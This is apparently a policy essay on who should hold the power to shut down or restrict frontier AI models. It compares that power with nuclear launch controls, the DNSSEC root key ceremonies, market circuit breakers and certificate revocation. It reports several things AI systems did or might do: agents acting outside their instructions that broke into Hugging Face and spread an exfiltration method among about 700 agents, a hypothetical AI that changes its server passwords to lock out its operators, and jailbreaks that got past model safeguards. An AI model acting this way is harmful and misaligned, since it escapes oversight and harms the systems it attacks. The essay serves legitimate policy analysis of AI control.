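No group of key-holders has ever controlled a frontier AI model, so nobody knows how carefully or quickly such a group would act. But shared control has a long record in two other fields. The US military forbids anyone to work alone on a nuclear weapon, and since 2010 the organization that coordinates the internet's domain names has relied on outside volunteers to help it use its most important cryptographic key.

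### Two people in the room

The two-person rule requires at least two people to be present whenever anyone has authorized access to a nuclear weapon. According to *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of the Department of Defense's official handbook, both must have passed a screening that includes a security investigation, a medical evaluation and an interview. Each must also know the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong.

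The U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013) describes how the two-person rule works in practice. Commanders mark out "no-lone zones" around weapons and critical parts. A lone person in a zone who has the opportunity to tamper with something is in violation, even if they don't tamper with it. Two people with only interim certification cannot form a team, and the guard at the entrance cannot count as the second person for someone inside. If one member of a team starts an unauthorized act, the other must immediately try to stop it. The rule has an exception for emergencies that threaten people's safety or a weapon's security.

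The work therefore requires two people, but either one can and must interrupt it. The rule protects against a careless or disloyal individual, but not against two people who conspire or an army that captures the base.

### Coded locks and who has the codes

A permissive action link (PAL) is a coded lock in or attached to a nuclear weapon that prevents anyone from arming or launching it without the right code. Bellovin (2004), in *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography*, says it is meant to stop enemies, terrorists, allies and rogue American troops. Allies were the original reason for the locks. In the early 1960s, the United States kept nuclear weapons at bases in Europe, and officials worried about the host countries and about Soviet-bloc troops overrunning a base. According to *When your security is too secure*, a 2025 mailing-list post, senior generals took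 the order to install the locks as a sign that President Kennedy distrusted them.

Some weapons can also be disabled. The Defense Department's handbook describes one system that lets a person disable a warhead's essential parts by hand without an explosion, and another that automatically destroys critical parts if it detects unauthorized access.

The code on the US president's card only proves the president's identity, according to *All the King's Weapons*, a report for the Federation of American Scientists (Knight-Boyle, 2025). The president does not carry the codes that unlock the missiles.

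1. The president chooses a strike plan and gives the order to a military command center, probably the one at the Pentagon.
2. The center sends the launch crews an encrypted message of about 150 characters. It contains the plan, the launch time, codes that prove the order is genuine and codes that unlock the missiles.
3. Each crew of two officers compares the authentication codes with a sealed card from its safe.
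4. The crew enters the unlock codes, and both officers turn their keys at the same moment. At one Minuteman site that is now a museum, the switches were 12 feet apart so that nobody could turn both, according to the National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday*.
5. The two turns count as one vote. Five crews share control of 50 missiles, and two votes launch them.

This is a 2-of-5 threshold scheme in which each vote also needs two people. One rogue crew can't launch, but two crews can carry out an order even if the other three refuse. If at least one officer in each of four crews refused, only one vote would remain, but a command aircraft could still supply the second.

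The designers also planned for crews that stop responding. The War Zone's *No, The United States Doesn’t Have An Automatic “Dead Hand” Trigger* explains that crews must answer a prompt every six hours. If they don't answer within ten minutes, the missiles become able to receive launch orders from command aircraft, but they still cannot launch without a valid order.

Sharing control this way adds little delay. The command center could send the message within a minute of the president's order, and land-based missiles could launch as little as two minutes after the crews receive it.

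### The president decides alone

These checks apply only after the president has decided. The Congressional Research Service's *Authority to Launch Nuclear Forces* (2024) states that the president can order a nuclear strike without anyone's agreement, and that neither the military nor Congress can overrule the order. If missiles appeared to be on their way, the president might have less than ten minutes to decide. Kennedy said in 1962 that there was no logical reason for a president to have this power and that presidents had it because of history.

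Military officers must refuse an illegal order. Robert Kehler, a former commander of US nuclear forces, told Knight-Boyle that if a president called unexpectedly to ask for a strike, officers should say they needed more information. But the Congressional Research Service expects legal doubts to lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to refusal.

Officials have occasionally tried to add a second decision-maker informally. In 1974, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger, worried about President Nixon's behavior, told officers to check any launch order with him or the secretary of state. Near the end of President Trump's first term, General Mark Milley, the country's senior military officer, asked officers to call him about any such order. Neither man had the legal power to veto an order, and Milley later told Congress that his position was in the "chain of communication", not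 the chain of command.

The American nuclear system is therefore good evidence that several people can carry out a decision together, but hardly any evidence that they can make one together. An AI company could copy the launch room by requiring two engineers to approve every shutdown. This would stop a disgruntled employee from taking Fable offline alone, but it would not have affected the June order, because the two engineers would have confirmed that Lutnick's letter was genuine.

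### The always/never dilemma

Peter Feaver, a political scientist at Duke University, calls the central problem of nuclear control the always/never dilemma. Feaver (2017) told a Senate committee in *Use of Nuclear Weapons Authority* that the weapons must always be available if the president orders their use, even after a devastating attack. Otherwise an enemy might hope to win by striking first. But the weapons must never explode by accident or without authorization.

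Keeping nuclear weapons usable after an attack can conflict with preventing their unauthorized use. If more commanders could launch on their own authority, an enemy could not disarm the country by killing its leaders, but a confused or disloyal commander could start a war. Feaver thinks there is no permanent solution because the right balance changes with technology and relations between countries.

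The Defense Department sets numerical limits for part of the "never" side. In normal conditions, before a weapon receives the signals to arm it, the chance of a nuclear explosion must be no more than one in a billion over the weapon's lifetime. In a crash or a fire, the limit is one in a million per accident.

Designers can justify putting many locks on nuclear weapons, even though each might delay an authorized launch, because an unauthorized explosion would be so terrible. Locks on the power to revoke an AI capability pose the same dilemma, since they can prevent both wrongful revocations and necessary ones, but the balance of harm may be different. With a dangerous AI model, failing to revoke may do more harm than revoking wrongly, and if so, each extra lock makes the worse error more likely.

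Feaver also warns against relying too heavily on equipment. The rules for using a lock matter more than the lock, and the people who follow the rules matter most. When superiors impose controls that might stop people from doing their jobs, those people find ways around the controls, often without telling anyone. Feaver calls this the "paradox of control".

### Whether the launch code was all zeros

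The best-known example of such a workaround is disputed. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, alleged in 2004 that the Air Force had set the unlock code for its Minuteman missiles to 00000000 because it worried more about delaying a launch than about preventing an unauthorized one. The Air Force told Congress that nobody had ever used eight zeros to enable a Minuteman, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014).

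Blair (2015) replied by quoting the Air Force's own manuals. The 1973 manual instructed crews to keep the eight code switches at 00000000 "under normal conditions". The launch checklist then instructed them to turn the enabling switch, with no step for entering another code. A code-entry step first appeared in the March 1978 manual, after the Air Force had installed new panels.

This is strong evidence that the switches were normally at zero. The claim that they stayed there during a launch relies on the missing step and Blair's own experience. Together, these are still more convincing than a bare denial. Bellovin made a narrower objection in *The secret code is 00000000* (2004), that Blair had confused PALs with a separate kind of control system. If so, it is wrong to say that the PAL codes were zeros, although the missiles may still have had a useless lock.

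The official history of Strategic Air Command for 1977, which Blair also quotes, describes the new panels as a way to remove the enabling code from the launch center. Until then, the crews had the code, which makes its exact digits less important. The lock could do little to stop them from launching without an order, so the main protection was the need for several officers to cooperate.

The Air Force made the change because it wanted fewer crews. That meant more frequent shifts, so it decided to let one officer nap on duty and used the new lock to compensate for having only one officer awake. Blair says crews had already been napping for years, in violation of the two-person rule. Crews were still breaking rules in 2013, when the Air Force punished officers at two bases for leaving the blast door open while one of them slept (Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Leaving the Door Open to More Scrutiny*).

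An AI scheme could fail in the same way. Suppose a stop order needs signatures from three of five institutions, even at night. After a few false alarms, tired officials might leave their signing devices with one duty officer, who could then meet the three-signature rule alone.

### The key at the top of the domain name system

The domain name system translates names such as example.org into the numerical addresses that computers use. An extension called DNSSEC adds digital signatures so a computer can detect a forged answer. The signatures form a chain in which the top level, or root, authenticates .org, and .org authenticates example.org.

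The root key signing key is at the start of this chain. Resolvers, the servers that look up names for users, keep a copy of its public half to check everything below it. The secret half signs only a small set of other keys. Verisign, which maintains the root, uses those keys for three months to sign the root's contents. ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates internet names, manages the root key through a function called IANA.

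Four times a year, people meet at one of two secure sites, in California and Virginia, to use the key.

1. A month or two beforehand, Verisign sends ICANN a file of the public keys it wants signed for the next quarter, as CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023) explains.
2. On the day, an ICANN employee called the ceremony administrator leads the participants in. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022) lets the administrator pass the outer three security tiers alone, but requires a witness to enter the ceremony room or the safe room.
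3. Two other people open the two safes. One safe contains the hardware security modules (HSMs), which store the key. The other contains safe-deposit boxes.
4. Volunteers called crypto officers take smart cards from the boxes. Opening a box requires both the officer's key and a key that the administrator has, according to Stackscale's *Root DNSSEC KSK ceremony*.
5. The participants check the seals and serial numbers on the tamper-evident bags, a task that a volunteer describes in APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025).
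6. Three of the seven officers' cards activate an HSM, which signs Verisign's keys without releasing the root key.
7. Staff put the equipment and cards into new sealed bags and lock them away.

A separate group of volunteers could help restore the key from a backup if ICANN lost its hardware security modules. BTW Media's *DNSSEC key rollover and the governance of irreversible mistakes* reports that this requires five of seven recovery shares. The higher threshold makes sense because recovery would be very rare, and a thief who carried it out would have a copy of the key itself.

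ICANN broadcasts the ceremonies live and keeps the recordings. IANA's *DNSSEC Information* also links to the scripts, logs, photographs and independent audit reports. Anyone can use these records to check whether the participants followed the procedure, whereas the public has no way to check whether nuclear launch crews followed theirs.

However, the volunteers only check that the right people are using the right equipment in the right order. They don't decide what should be in the root. An AI key-holder would also have to judge whether a model was dangerous, from evidence that might be too sensitive to broadcast. Like missile launches, the ceremonies are a poor test of that kind of judgment.

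The root key system is also default-off, because its signatures expire. If nobody held a ceremony, resolvers that check signatures would eventually start rejecting answers, and many people would lose access to websites and email. To prevent this, ICANN holds ceremonies well before the signatures are needed. IANA's *Key Signing Ceremonies* lists a ceremony on February 11, 2026, that signed keys for a quarter beginning 49 days later, and one on April 30 that signed keys for a quarter beginning 62 days later.

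### A jammed safe and a pandemic

That margin proved useful in February 2020, when the lock on one of the safes in California failed during maintenance. ICANN postponed the ceremony for several days while workers drilled the safe open, and no signatures expired.

Weeks later, the pandemic kept the volunteers from traveling. Several officers sent their deposit-box keys to ICANN in tamper-evident bags and watched remotely while a small staff ran the April ceremony. The staff signed enough keys for nine months instead of three so that they could postpone the next ceremony.

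This was a sensible adaptation, but it weakened the physical separation. ICANN's staff now had both keys to each box, and the remaining protection was that the volunteers would notice a broken seal or a departure from the script. Three-of-seven schemes easily handle one illness or missed flight, but they are much more vulnerable to an event that keeps everybody at home. A group of AI key-holders would also need a plan for such an event, preferably one that keeps the keys in separate places.

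Replacing the root key has been harder than using it. ICANN postponed the first replacement from 2017 to 2018 because many network operators had not updated their systems. Verisign's *2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover* explains that the pandemic disrupted the plan to replace the key every three years. ICANN generated another key in 2023 but abandoned it because the hardware security module (HSM) model was reaching the end of its life, according to slides from NOG.fi, a Finnish network operators' group.

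The new key, generated in 2024, took over on October 11, 2026. ICANN reported that the change had gone as planned, though some systems had problems (JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026)). It plans to revoke the old key on January 11, 2027, by publishing it marked as revoked, so that resolvers stop trusting it. Three months is a reasonable wait for a key that nobody is known to have stolen, since it gives slower operators time to update, but it would be too long for a model that was helping people attack hospitals.

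### What an HSM certificate covers

FIPS 140-3 is the US government's security standard for devices and software that handle cryptographic keys. Accredited laboratories test each product, and American and Canadian authorities then certify it at one of four levels. For hardware, Level 2 requires that tampering leave visible evidence. At Level 3, the device must also identify each operator individually and erase its unprotected secrets if someone opens its cover. Level 4 adds stronger protection against physical attacks, including attempts to disrupt the device with abnormal voltages or temperatures.

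ICANN used to require Level 4 certification under an earlier version of the FIPS 140 standard, which left it with very few suppliers. ICANN's *Proposal for Root Zone KSK Algorithm Rollover* (2026) says that its rules now accept Level 3 under FIPS 140-3, and that a Thales device stores the new root key. ICANN gave up some certified protection against physical attack in return for a wider choice of suppliers. This is easier to justify because the device is usually kept in a sealed bag inside a guarded safe.

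A certificate applies to particular versions of the hardware and firmware, running in an approved configuration. It does not show whether the right people have the smart cards, whether three cards are in the same drawer, or whether the device will sign the order shown on the screen.

Shared control also depends on human procedure. In the internet's root key ceremony, for example, Verisign's representative reads out a short fingerprint of the company's file, and the others compare it with the one on the screen. AI key-holders could do the same with a stop order to make sure they were all approving the same text, but they would still have to decide whether the order was right.

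### Whether restoring a model is more like a launch

The nuclear and root-key systems put their strictest controls on acts that could do great harm if done by the wrong person. Launching a nuclear missile takes several people, but any one team member must interrupt an unauthorized act. If lawmakers copied the launch procedure for revocation, they would make it hard to stop an AI model. At the invented error rates from the previous section, a rule requiring four of five holders to sign a stop order would miss 26 percent of real dangers.

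Restoring a withdrawn model is a better analogue of a nuclear launch, because it exposes people to the danger again. Suppose four of the five holders must agree before a model returns, and they judge it afresh with the same error rates. A dangerous model would return in only 0.67 percent of cases, and a harmless one would stay offline in 8.1 percent, the same rates as when any two holders can revoke. More officials had to approve the return of Fable and Mythos than had ordered their shutdown, which was roughly this arrangement, though nobody had planned it.

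Publishing a model's weights is even more like launching a missile, because neither the missile nor the copies of the weights can be recalled. Restoring a hosted model needs less caution than publishing its weights, because its operator can take it offline again the same evening if it turns out to be dangerous.

The nuclear analogy has a serious weakness. Everyone hopes a missile will stay in its silo, but people may need a model that has been taken offline. The June shutdown, for example, delayed the defensive work of Mythos's users. For a model that hospitals and power companies use every day, the root key may be the better comparison, because its operators work weeks ahead to make sure the service never lapses.

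The right threshold depends partly on how many people rely on the model. If a model was released last week, it may be reasonable to let two of five holders stop it and require four to restart it. If the model runs inside thousands of other products, the same rule could keep a harmless service offline for weeks because two holders were unconvinced that it was safe. Holders who expected that might also hesitate to stop the model.

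## The case against any standing shutdown power

Lawmakers could give nobody a standing power to order a shutdown, instead of trying to decide how many key-holders should share it. Developers could still withdraw their own products, and courts could still enforce general laws.

Few people oppose every standing shutdown power. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, and an essay in the Washington Examiner come closest. The Center for Data Innovation, a technology think tank, and the security specialists who opposed the June order mostly object to sweeping or unexplained shutdowns. These arguments still make a serious case that a shutdown power would do more harm than good.

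### Why critics expect overuse

Developers release more capable models every few months, so if officials treat a new capability as a danger in itself, every release gives them a reason to act. Londono, a Cato analyst, warned in May 2026 that an administration that meets every advance with "panic and heavier regulation" doesn't have much of a policy. Responding this way once would also make harsher rules likely when stronger models arrived. *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* (Londono, October 2026) adds that the government's power to punish AI companies "faces few clear limits".

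Even if nobody abuses a power, its wording can also make it too broad. In 2013, the countries in the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates export controls, agreed to restrict "intrusion software". The language was so broad that it covered people who report software flaws or respond to attacks. Katie Moussouris, who read the Amazon report for Anthropic, spent years helping to negotiate exemptions for them. Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, which she wrote, argues that the June order was too broad in the same way. Fable had refused to review code for security problems but agreed to fix it, and finding, fixing and testing flaws is routine work for defenders.

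Even rare shutdowns could make companies less open. In *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority*, an article for the Center for Data Innovation, Maldonado expects companies to share less about vulnerabilities if sharing leads to recalls. Amazon's report to Anthropic ended in a worldwide shutdown, so the next company that finds a jailbreak may hesitate to tell anyone.

These are good reasons to fear overuse, but the evidence for it consists largely of one order, which officials issued without a law designed for the purpose. Perez's incident count suggests underuse instead, since nobody stopped the system in most of the recorded cases. Those cases mostly involved ordinary harms, though, and officials may well ignore deepfakes while overreacting to anything that sounds like a cyber weapon.

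### Suppliers who obey and customers who leave

The Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) imagines an AI system that has disabled air traffic control and changed the passwords on its own servers, locking out the people trying to stop it. The writers, who describe themselves as lawyers and technologists, conclude that "good science fiction makes for bad policy". They prefer rigorous testing, security by design and resilience, and they object that a mandated switch would give attackers a new target.

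The scenario shows a weakness in the AI Kill Switch Act, which relies on the developer to carry out the order. But a cloud company could cut the servers' power or network connection. The scenario is therefore a better argument for putting a switch beyond the model's reach than for having no switch.

Foreign suppliers are a harder problem. Within days of the June order, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model. According to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026), it could match models such as Claude Opus 4.8 at agentic tasks. The Commerce Department had no way to take GLM-5.2 away from a criminal, even though it could cut off a hospital's security team from Fable in one evening.

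Customers may also prefer a product that nobody can take away. In an interview with Hendrix (2026), *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos Export Ban*, the former Facebook security chief said it was lucky that Fable had been available so briefly. If Opus 4.8 had disappeared instead, he said, systems around the world would have failed, because most companies have no backup model or have never tested one. Stamos expects companies now to keep an open-weight model in reserve. Maldonado expects them to split work among suppliers and to hesitate before using the best American models for anything critical, and calls this "a real tax on productivity".

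Both are predictions, and neither comes with figures for lost customers. Paying the extra cost would also reduce the harm from a wrongful revocation, because a hospital with a tested backup loses less when a model goes offline. But if the backup has open weights, the threat of revocation has moved some users to a model that no one can revoke.

### How far behind open-weight models are

If attackers will soon be able to download an equally capable model, revoking a hosted one only delays them until then. The *Open Letter on Transparent AI Cyber Protections*, which Stamos organized in June, made this point to the administration, saying that Chinese open-weight models were "only months behind". Nearly 150 security leaders had signed it by June 16, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026).

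*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap between open-weight and proprietary models by taking an open-weight model's score on an index of many tests and counting the days since a public proprietary model first reached it. On December 3, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on November 4, and it grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

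The gap is wider in cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published in October for the research group Epoch AI, estimated that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 matched the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. Britain's AI Security Institute had tested two earlier models in July, and its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put them four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025.

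AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares Kimi with one of the models in the June order. The two did about equally well in tests on three new simulated networks. Moonshot published Kimi's weights 148 days after Anthropic released Mythos 5. Even if the government had never let Mythos 5 return, anyone with enough computing power could have run a model with similar hacking abilities from then on.

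### A danger of weeks and a danger of years

The value of that time depends on how long the danger lasts. Let *g* be the gap, *a* the time the hosted model has already been available, and *d* how much longer the danger would last without a revocation. If the harm is spread evenly over time, a revocation can prevent at most (*g* − *a*) / *d* of it, with that fraction limited to between 0 and 1.

| Remaining danger | New model, 3-month gap | New model, 6.5-month gap | Model 4 months old, 6.5-month gap |
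|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 year | 25% | 54% | 21% |
| 5 years | 5% | 11% | 4% |

A flaw in a popular program might be dangerous for three weeks if its maker is already preparing an update. Revoking the model could protect users until the update arrives, even if an equally capable model became available months later. Flaws in industrial equipment that owners rarely replace might remain dangerous for five years. Revocation would then only postpone most of the harm, unless people used the time to fix the equipment.

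The benefit of revoking a model also depends on its age. If open-weight models trail the frontier by three months, revoking a four-month-old model gains nothing, because an equally capable open-weight model is probably already available. Fable was three days old in June, so nearly all of those three months remained.

Substitutes also raise the probability of danger needed to justify revocation. If a missed revocation does 99 times as much harm as a wrongful one, revocation is justified once the danger is more than 1 percent likely. If substitutes mean that revocation can prevent only 5 percent of that harm, the ratio falls to about 5 to 1 and the threshold rises to about 17 percent. Substitutes are therefore a good reason to demand stronger evidence before revoking a capability over a long-lasting danger, but not a reason to rule out revocation altogether.

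### What an average gap hides

The average lag can be badly wrong for a particular ability. By Raschka's measure, Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 was 95 days behind at launch. But The Decoder reported that when the British and American institutes tested it on hacking tasks, it trailed the leading US models by a wide margin and could not complete the hardest levels of a test based on flaws in Chrome. AISI also warns against applying its cybersecurity results to other fields, so a six-month gap in hacking does not show how soon an open model could help someone make a pathogen.

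The estimated gap also depends on the choice of test. An earlier comparison of 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?*, found that open models trailed by four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model for questions they have seen, so public tests probably make open models look better than they are. Revoking a hosted model could therefore gain more time than the headline figures suggest.

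An attacker may not need the best model. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, found that GLM-5.3 could use published Firefox fixes to attack people who had not yet received the update, with about $1,000 of computing power. For that kind of attack, the best models already had no useful lead over GLM-5.3.

Maldonado would therefore require officials to show that a capability is not already available in open-weight or foreign systems before they restrict a hosted model. If Anthropic's tests with Haiku and Kimi K2.7 were right, this rule would have prevented the June order. The rule is sensible for open weights, but a capability's availability in other American hosted models should not block a restriction, because an agency could order their developers to withdraw those too.

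### Alternatives to a shutdown

Maldonado's main proposal comes from software security, where researchers report a flaw privately and give the maker time to fix it. The government would disclose a jailbreak to the developer in confidence, and the developer would have a fixed period to repair its safeguards and prove that the repair worked. Regulators would go further only if it failed to do so. In June, this process would have given Anthropic written evidence and a deadline longer than 90 minutes. The process would work less well if attackers already knew the technique, or if the two sides disagreed about whether there was anything to fix. Moussouris thought Anthropic could not remove the behavior in Amazon's report without making Fable worse for defenders. The false alarms from Anthropic's eventual classifier partly support this view.

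A narrower restriction could protect people while the developer works on a repair. Stamos would limit written rules to the ability to produce complete, working attacks, because finding individual bugs has become cheap and defenders need to do it. Maldonado suggests adding safeguards to that function or limiting the strongest models to approved users, and notes that Mythos 5 returned in June for about 100 approved American institutions. But these measures are also revocations, so somebody needs the authority to impose them if a developer refuses.

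Liability can apply to some uses of open-weight models that revocation cannot stop. Stamos would hold companies responsible for products such as apps that create fake nude pictures, or chatbots that encourage teenagers to harm themselves, whichever model they are built on. This approach suits businesses that have customers and bank accounts. It would do little to deter an anonymous criminal, and no company could pay for the damage from a large enough catastrophe.

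For open weights, the last chance to act is before publication. In August, Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* that simple techniques still got past those safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated tests. They work for Anthropic, a competitor, but AISI also found that safeguards barely hindered its tests of earlier open models. A review therefore has to be able to prevent publication, but an American agency has no such authority over a company in Beijing.

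Cato prefers voluntary rules. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) welcomed an October agreement between the White House and leading AI companies as a step toward self-regulation, but noted that it left questions open. Voluntary rules can adapt quickly, but they cannot stop a developer that decides to ignore them.

### What a delay can buy

A few months can be valuable if defenders use them. Fasano and colleagues report that the organizations in Project Glasswing, which had an early version of Mythos from April 2026, found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before GLM-5.3 made similar abilities available to everyone.

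Finding a vulnerability doesn't fix it, though. Krikorian, who accepts that a control can provide "friction and time", cites Anthropic's late-May count of 1,596 vulnerabilities disclosed to open-source projects, of which 97 had patches. At that rate, most of the flaws would still have been unpatched when an equally capable open model arrived. The June order made matters worse by taking Mythos away from the people doing the repairs. The value of delay is therefore a better argument for restricting a dangerous model to defenders than for shutting it down.

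Delay matters most for the newest abilities, and AISI has consistently found those in closed models. Progress in open models has also made some of their supporters less confident. After a wave of serious vulnerability disclosures in October, Lambert wrote in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026) that the cyber risks of AI had "started to materialize".

The argument from substitutes also assumes that the danger comes from people who want to misuse a model and will look for another one. But a shutdown power keeps nearly all its value against a model that causes harm on its own. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, stopping them would have ended the attack even if anyone could have downloaded an equally capable model, because nobody was trying to replace them.

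### Improvised powers

A shutdown happened in June even though no shutdown law existed. Lieu, the sponsor of the Kill Switch Act, argues that Washington "had to improvise with a blunt trade instrument" because the law offered nothing between inaction and a worldwide outage. Many opponents of the June order agree with at least part of this. Maldonado wants Congress to define the power and limit it. The signers of the open letter say they disagree about whether to regulate AI at all, but they ask that any rules come from a democratic process, rest on scientific tests and give companies time to repair their models. Stamos compares this with aviation, where a manufacturer knows why the government grounded its plane and what it must do to fly again.

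A consistent opponent of standing powers would also have to support removing the general ones, for example by having Congress declare that export law doesn't cover the use of hosted models. That would prevent a repeat of what happened in June, but if a developer refused to stop a dangerous agent, officials could only try persuasion or sue.

Defining a new power would not be enough if officials could still use export law. The Kill Switch Act as written would not have covered Fable, so officials facing a similar jailbreak would still have reason to turn to export law. To end the improvisation, Congress would have to create a narrower power that covers such cases and bar officials from using trade law to get around its limits.

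## How fast each holder can act

A shutdown power is useful only if its holder can act before most of the damage is done, so speed is the first test for comparing possible holders. The delay includes the time needed to detect the danger, decide to revoke the capability, carry out the decision, and confirm that the capability is gone. The choice of holder mainly affects the time needed to decide, so possible holders differ less in speed than one might expect.

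### Where the time goes

Detection took the longest in the Hugging Face break-in. The attack peaked between July 11 and 13, according to Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026). Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16, and OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer worried about its own data. An OpenAI monitoring tool raised an alert on July 19, and on July 20 OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI has since conceded that earlier signals could have prompted a faster response, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

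Another holder could not have read those signals sooner, because OpenAI had the logs. But after the July 16 announcement, an agency might have saved up to four days by asking every large developer that day to check whether its models were involved. The AI Kill Switch Act would not encourage such speed, since its 15-day reporting deadline would have allowed OpenAI to wait until August 4.

A developer can decide within minutes if its staff already have authority to pause a model. An agency has to get evidence from others and may want to check it. In June, about a day passed between Amazon's warning to the Treasury Secretary and the Commerce Department's letter.

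Unless a government holds a shutdown key, carrying out a revocation of a hosted model takes about the same time whoever orders it, because the developer or its cloud company still has to turn the model off.

Anyone can confirm that a whole public model is offline by sending it a request and getting no answer. Confirming that a developer has disabled one function is harder, because testers have to try the forbidden request in many forms. The Kill Switch Act sets no fixed deadline for Homeland Security to check that a company has complied.

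### How fast a revocation must be

An agent acting outside its instructions leaves the least time to respond. In July, one agent found a way to get data out of Hugging Face, and hundreds of others were using it within hours, according to an analysis by the research groups METR and Redwood Research that Forlini describes. About 700 agents eventually took part.

Human criminals can be faster still. CrowdStrike (2026), which sells protection against cyberattacks, found that in 2025 they took an average of 29 minutes to spread from the first system they entered to others, and 27 seconds in the fastest case. These figures don't describe agents working alone, but agents are quickly becoming able to do more of an attack by themselves. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates that the length of the hacking tasks they can complete alone doubled every 4.7 months between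 late 2024 and February 2026. Two later models beat that trend.

OpenAI's new rule may be too slow for the fastest attacks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets a 30-minute target for an alert and then gives staff 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. Together, these steps could take an hour, twice as long as the average intruder in CrowdStrike's data needed to spread.

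OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the July breach. If that is right, a response within an hour would have been soon enough. According to Axios, the company now wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures" for severe cases, which is sensible because no person or committee can assess an alert in 27 seconds.

The time available to respond to a misuse technique depends on who knows about it. Anthropic's draft severity scale gives a technique that is already public the highest score for discoverability, while one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential can score zero. If attackers are already using a technique against power grids or banks, Anthropic promises to begin temporary countermeasures as soon as it has confirmed the severity.

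By that standard, the 90-minute deadline in June is hard to justify, since Amazon had reported its finding privately. However, CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) says officials had heard that researchers at several other companies had also jailbroken Fable. It adds that AISI needed only six hours to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5. Because a privately reported technique may not stay secret, a deadline of a few days would have been reasonable, with a shorter one if the technique appeared online.

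A biological danger may build much more slowly. Suppose testers gradually discover that a model gives novices useful help with growing a dangerous virus. Those novices would still need materials, equipment and probably months of laboratory work, so officials usually have time for another week of tests. But revocation can't take back instructions that people have already saved, so it would make sense to restrict the model's answers on that subject at once and take longer to decide about the rest.

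For dangers that develop slowly, regular testing matters more than a quick revocation order. Helen Toner, who heads a technology policy center at Georgetown University, suggests in Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* that someone should assess each company's most capable models about every three months. She worries that testing tied to a release date will be rushed.

### Automatic halts on stock exchanges

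Stock exchanges save time in a crisis by deciding beforehand when to stop trading, so nobody has to judge whether the panic is justified. In the United States, a 7 percent fall in the main share index stops all trading for 15 minutes, according to the MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy. A fall of 13 percent stops it for another 15 minutes, and a fall of 20 percent ends trading for the day.

These halts took effect four times in March 2020, at the start of the pandemic. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found that prices swung more just after trading resumed, but that people also traded more and bought the stocks that had fallen hardest. It concluded that the halts helped stabilize the market. WFE, the exchanges' trade association, reached a similar conclusion and also found no "magnet effect", in which traders rush to sell because they expect a halt.

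The evidence is inconclusive. All four halts happened in one crisis, and WFE's members are the exchanges that impose such halts. BloombergQuint's *Do ‘Circuit Breakers’ Calm Markets or Panic Them?* says academic studies generally describe halts as prudent but offer little evidence that they reduce panic selling or later volatility.

China's new system for halting trading worked much worse in January 2016. It stopped trading for 15 minutes after a 5 percent change and for the rest of the day after 7 percent. The market reached both limits twice within four trading days, and the authorities suspended the system. The limits may have been too close together, since traders who returned after the first halt knew that a further fall of 2 percentage points would prevent them from selling until the next day.

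An AI developer could use automatic halts for events that are nearly always serious, such as an agent reaching the internet from a supposedly sealed test. The first halt should be short and affect only that job. Stopping a public model automatically would be much riskier, because no single number measures its danger the way a share index measures a fall in prices. If each request that Fable's cautious classifiers block could trigger a wider halt, the model would hardly ever run.

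### The revocation of 83,267 website certificates

A website's certificate is a file that lets a browser check that it has reached the genuine site. The companies that issue certificates must revoke faulty ones within 24 hours for the most serious faults, such as a stolen key or an unreliable check of who controls the site, and within five days for most others.

In July 2024 DigiCert, one of the largest certificate issuers, discovered that it had left out an underscore in one of its checks of who controls a site. The SANS Institute, which trains security specialists, considered the fault relatively minor and very unlikely to cause problems. Because the fault was in a check of site control, the 24-hour revocation deadline still applied to all 83,267 affected certificates, which belonged to 6,807 customers.

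According to *DigiCert* (Rowley, 2024), the company's own incident report, DigiCert notified its customers at 22:36 UTC on July 29. One of them, Alegeus Technologies, which runs employee-benefits websites, sued for breach of contract and asked a federal court in Utah for a temporary restraining order. The judge granted it at 18:50 UTC the next day, less than four hours before the deadline. The order allowed Alegeus to delay replacing its certificates by up to seven days, according to heise online's *DigiCert*.

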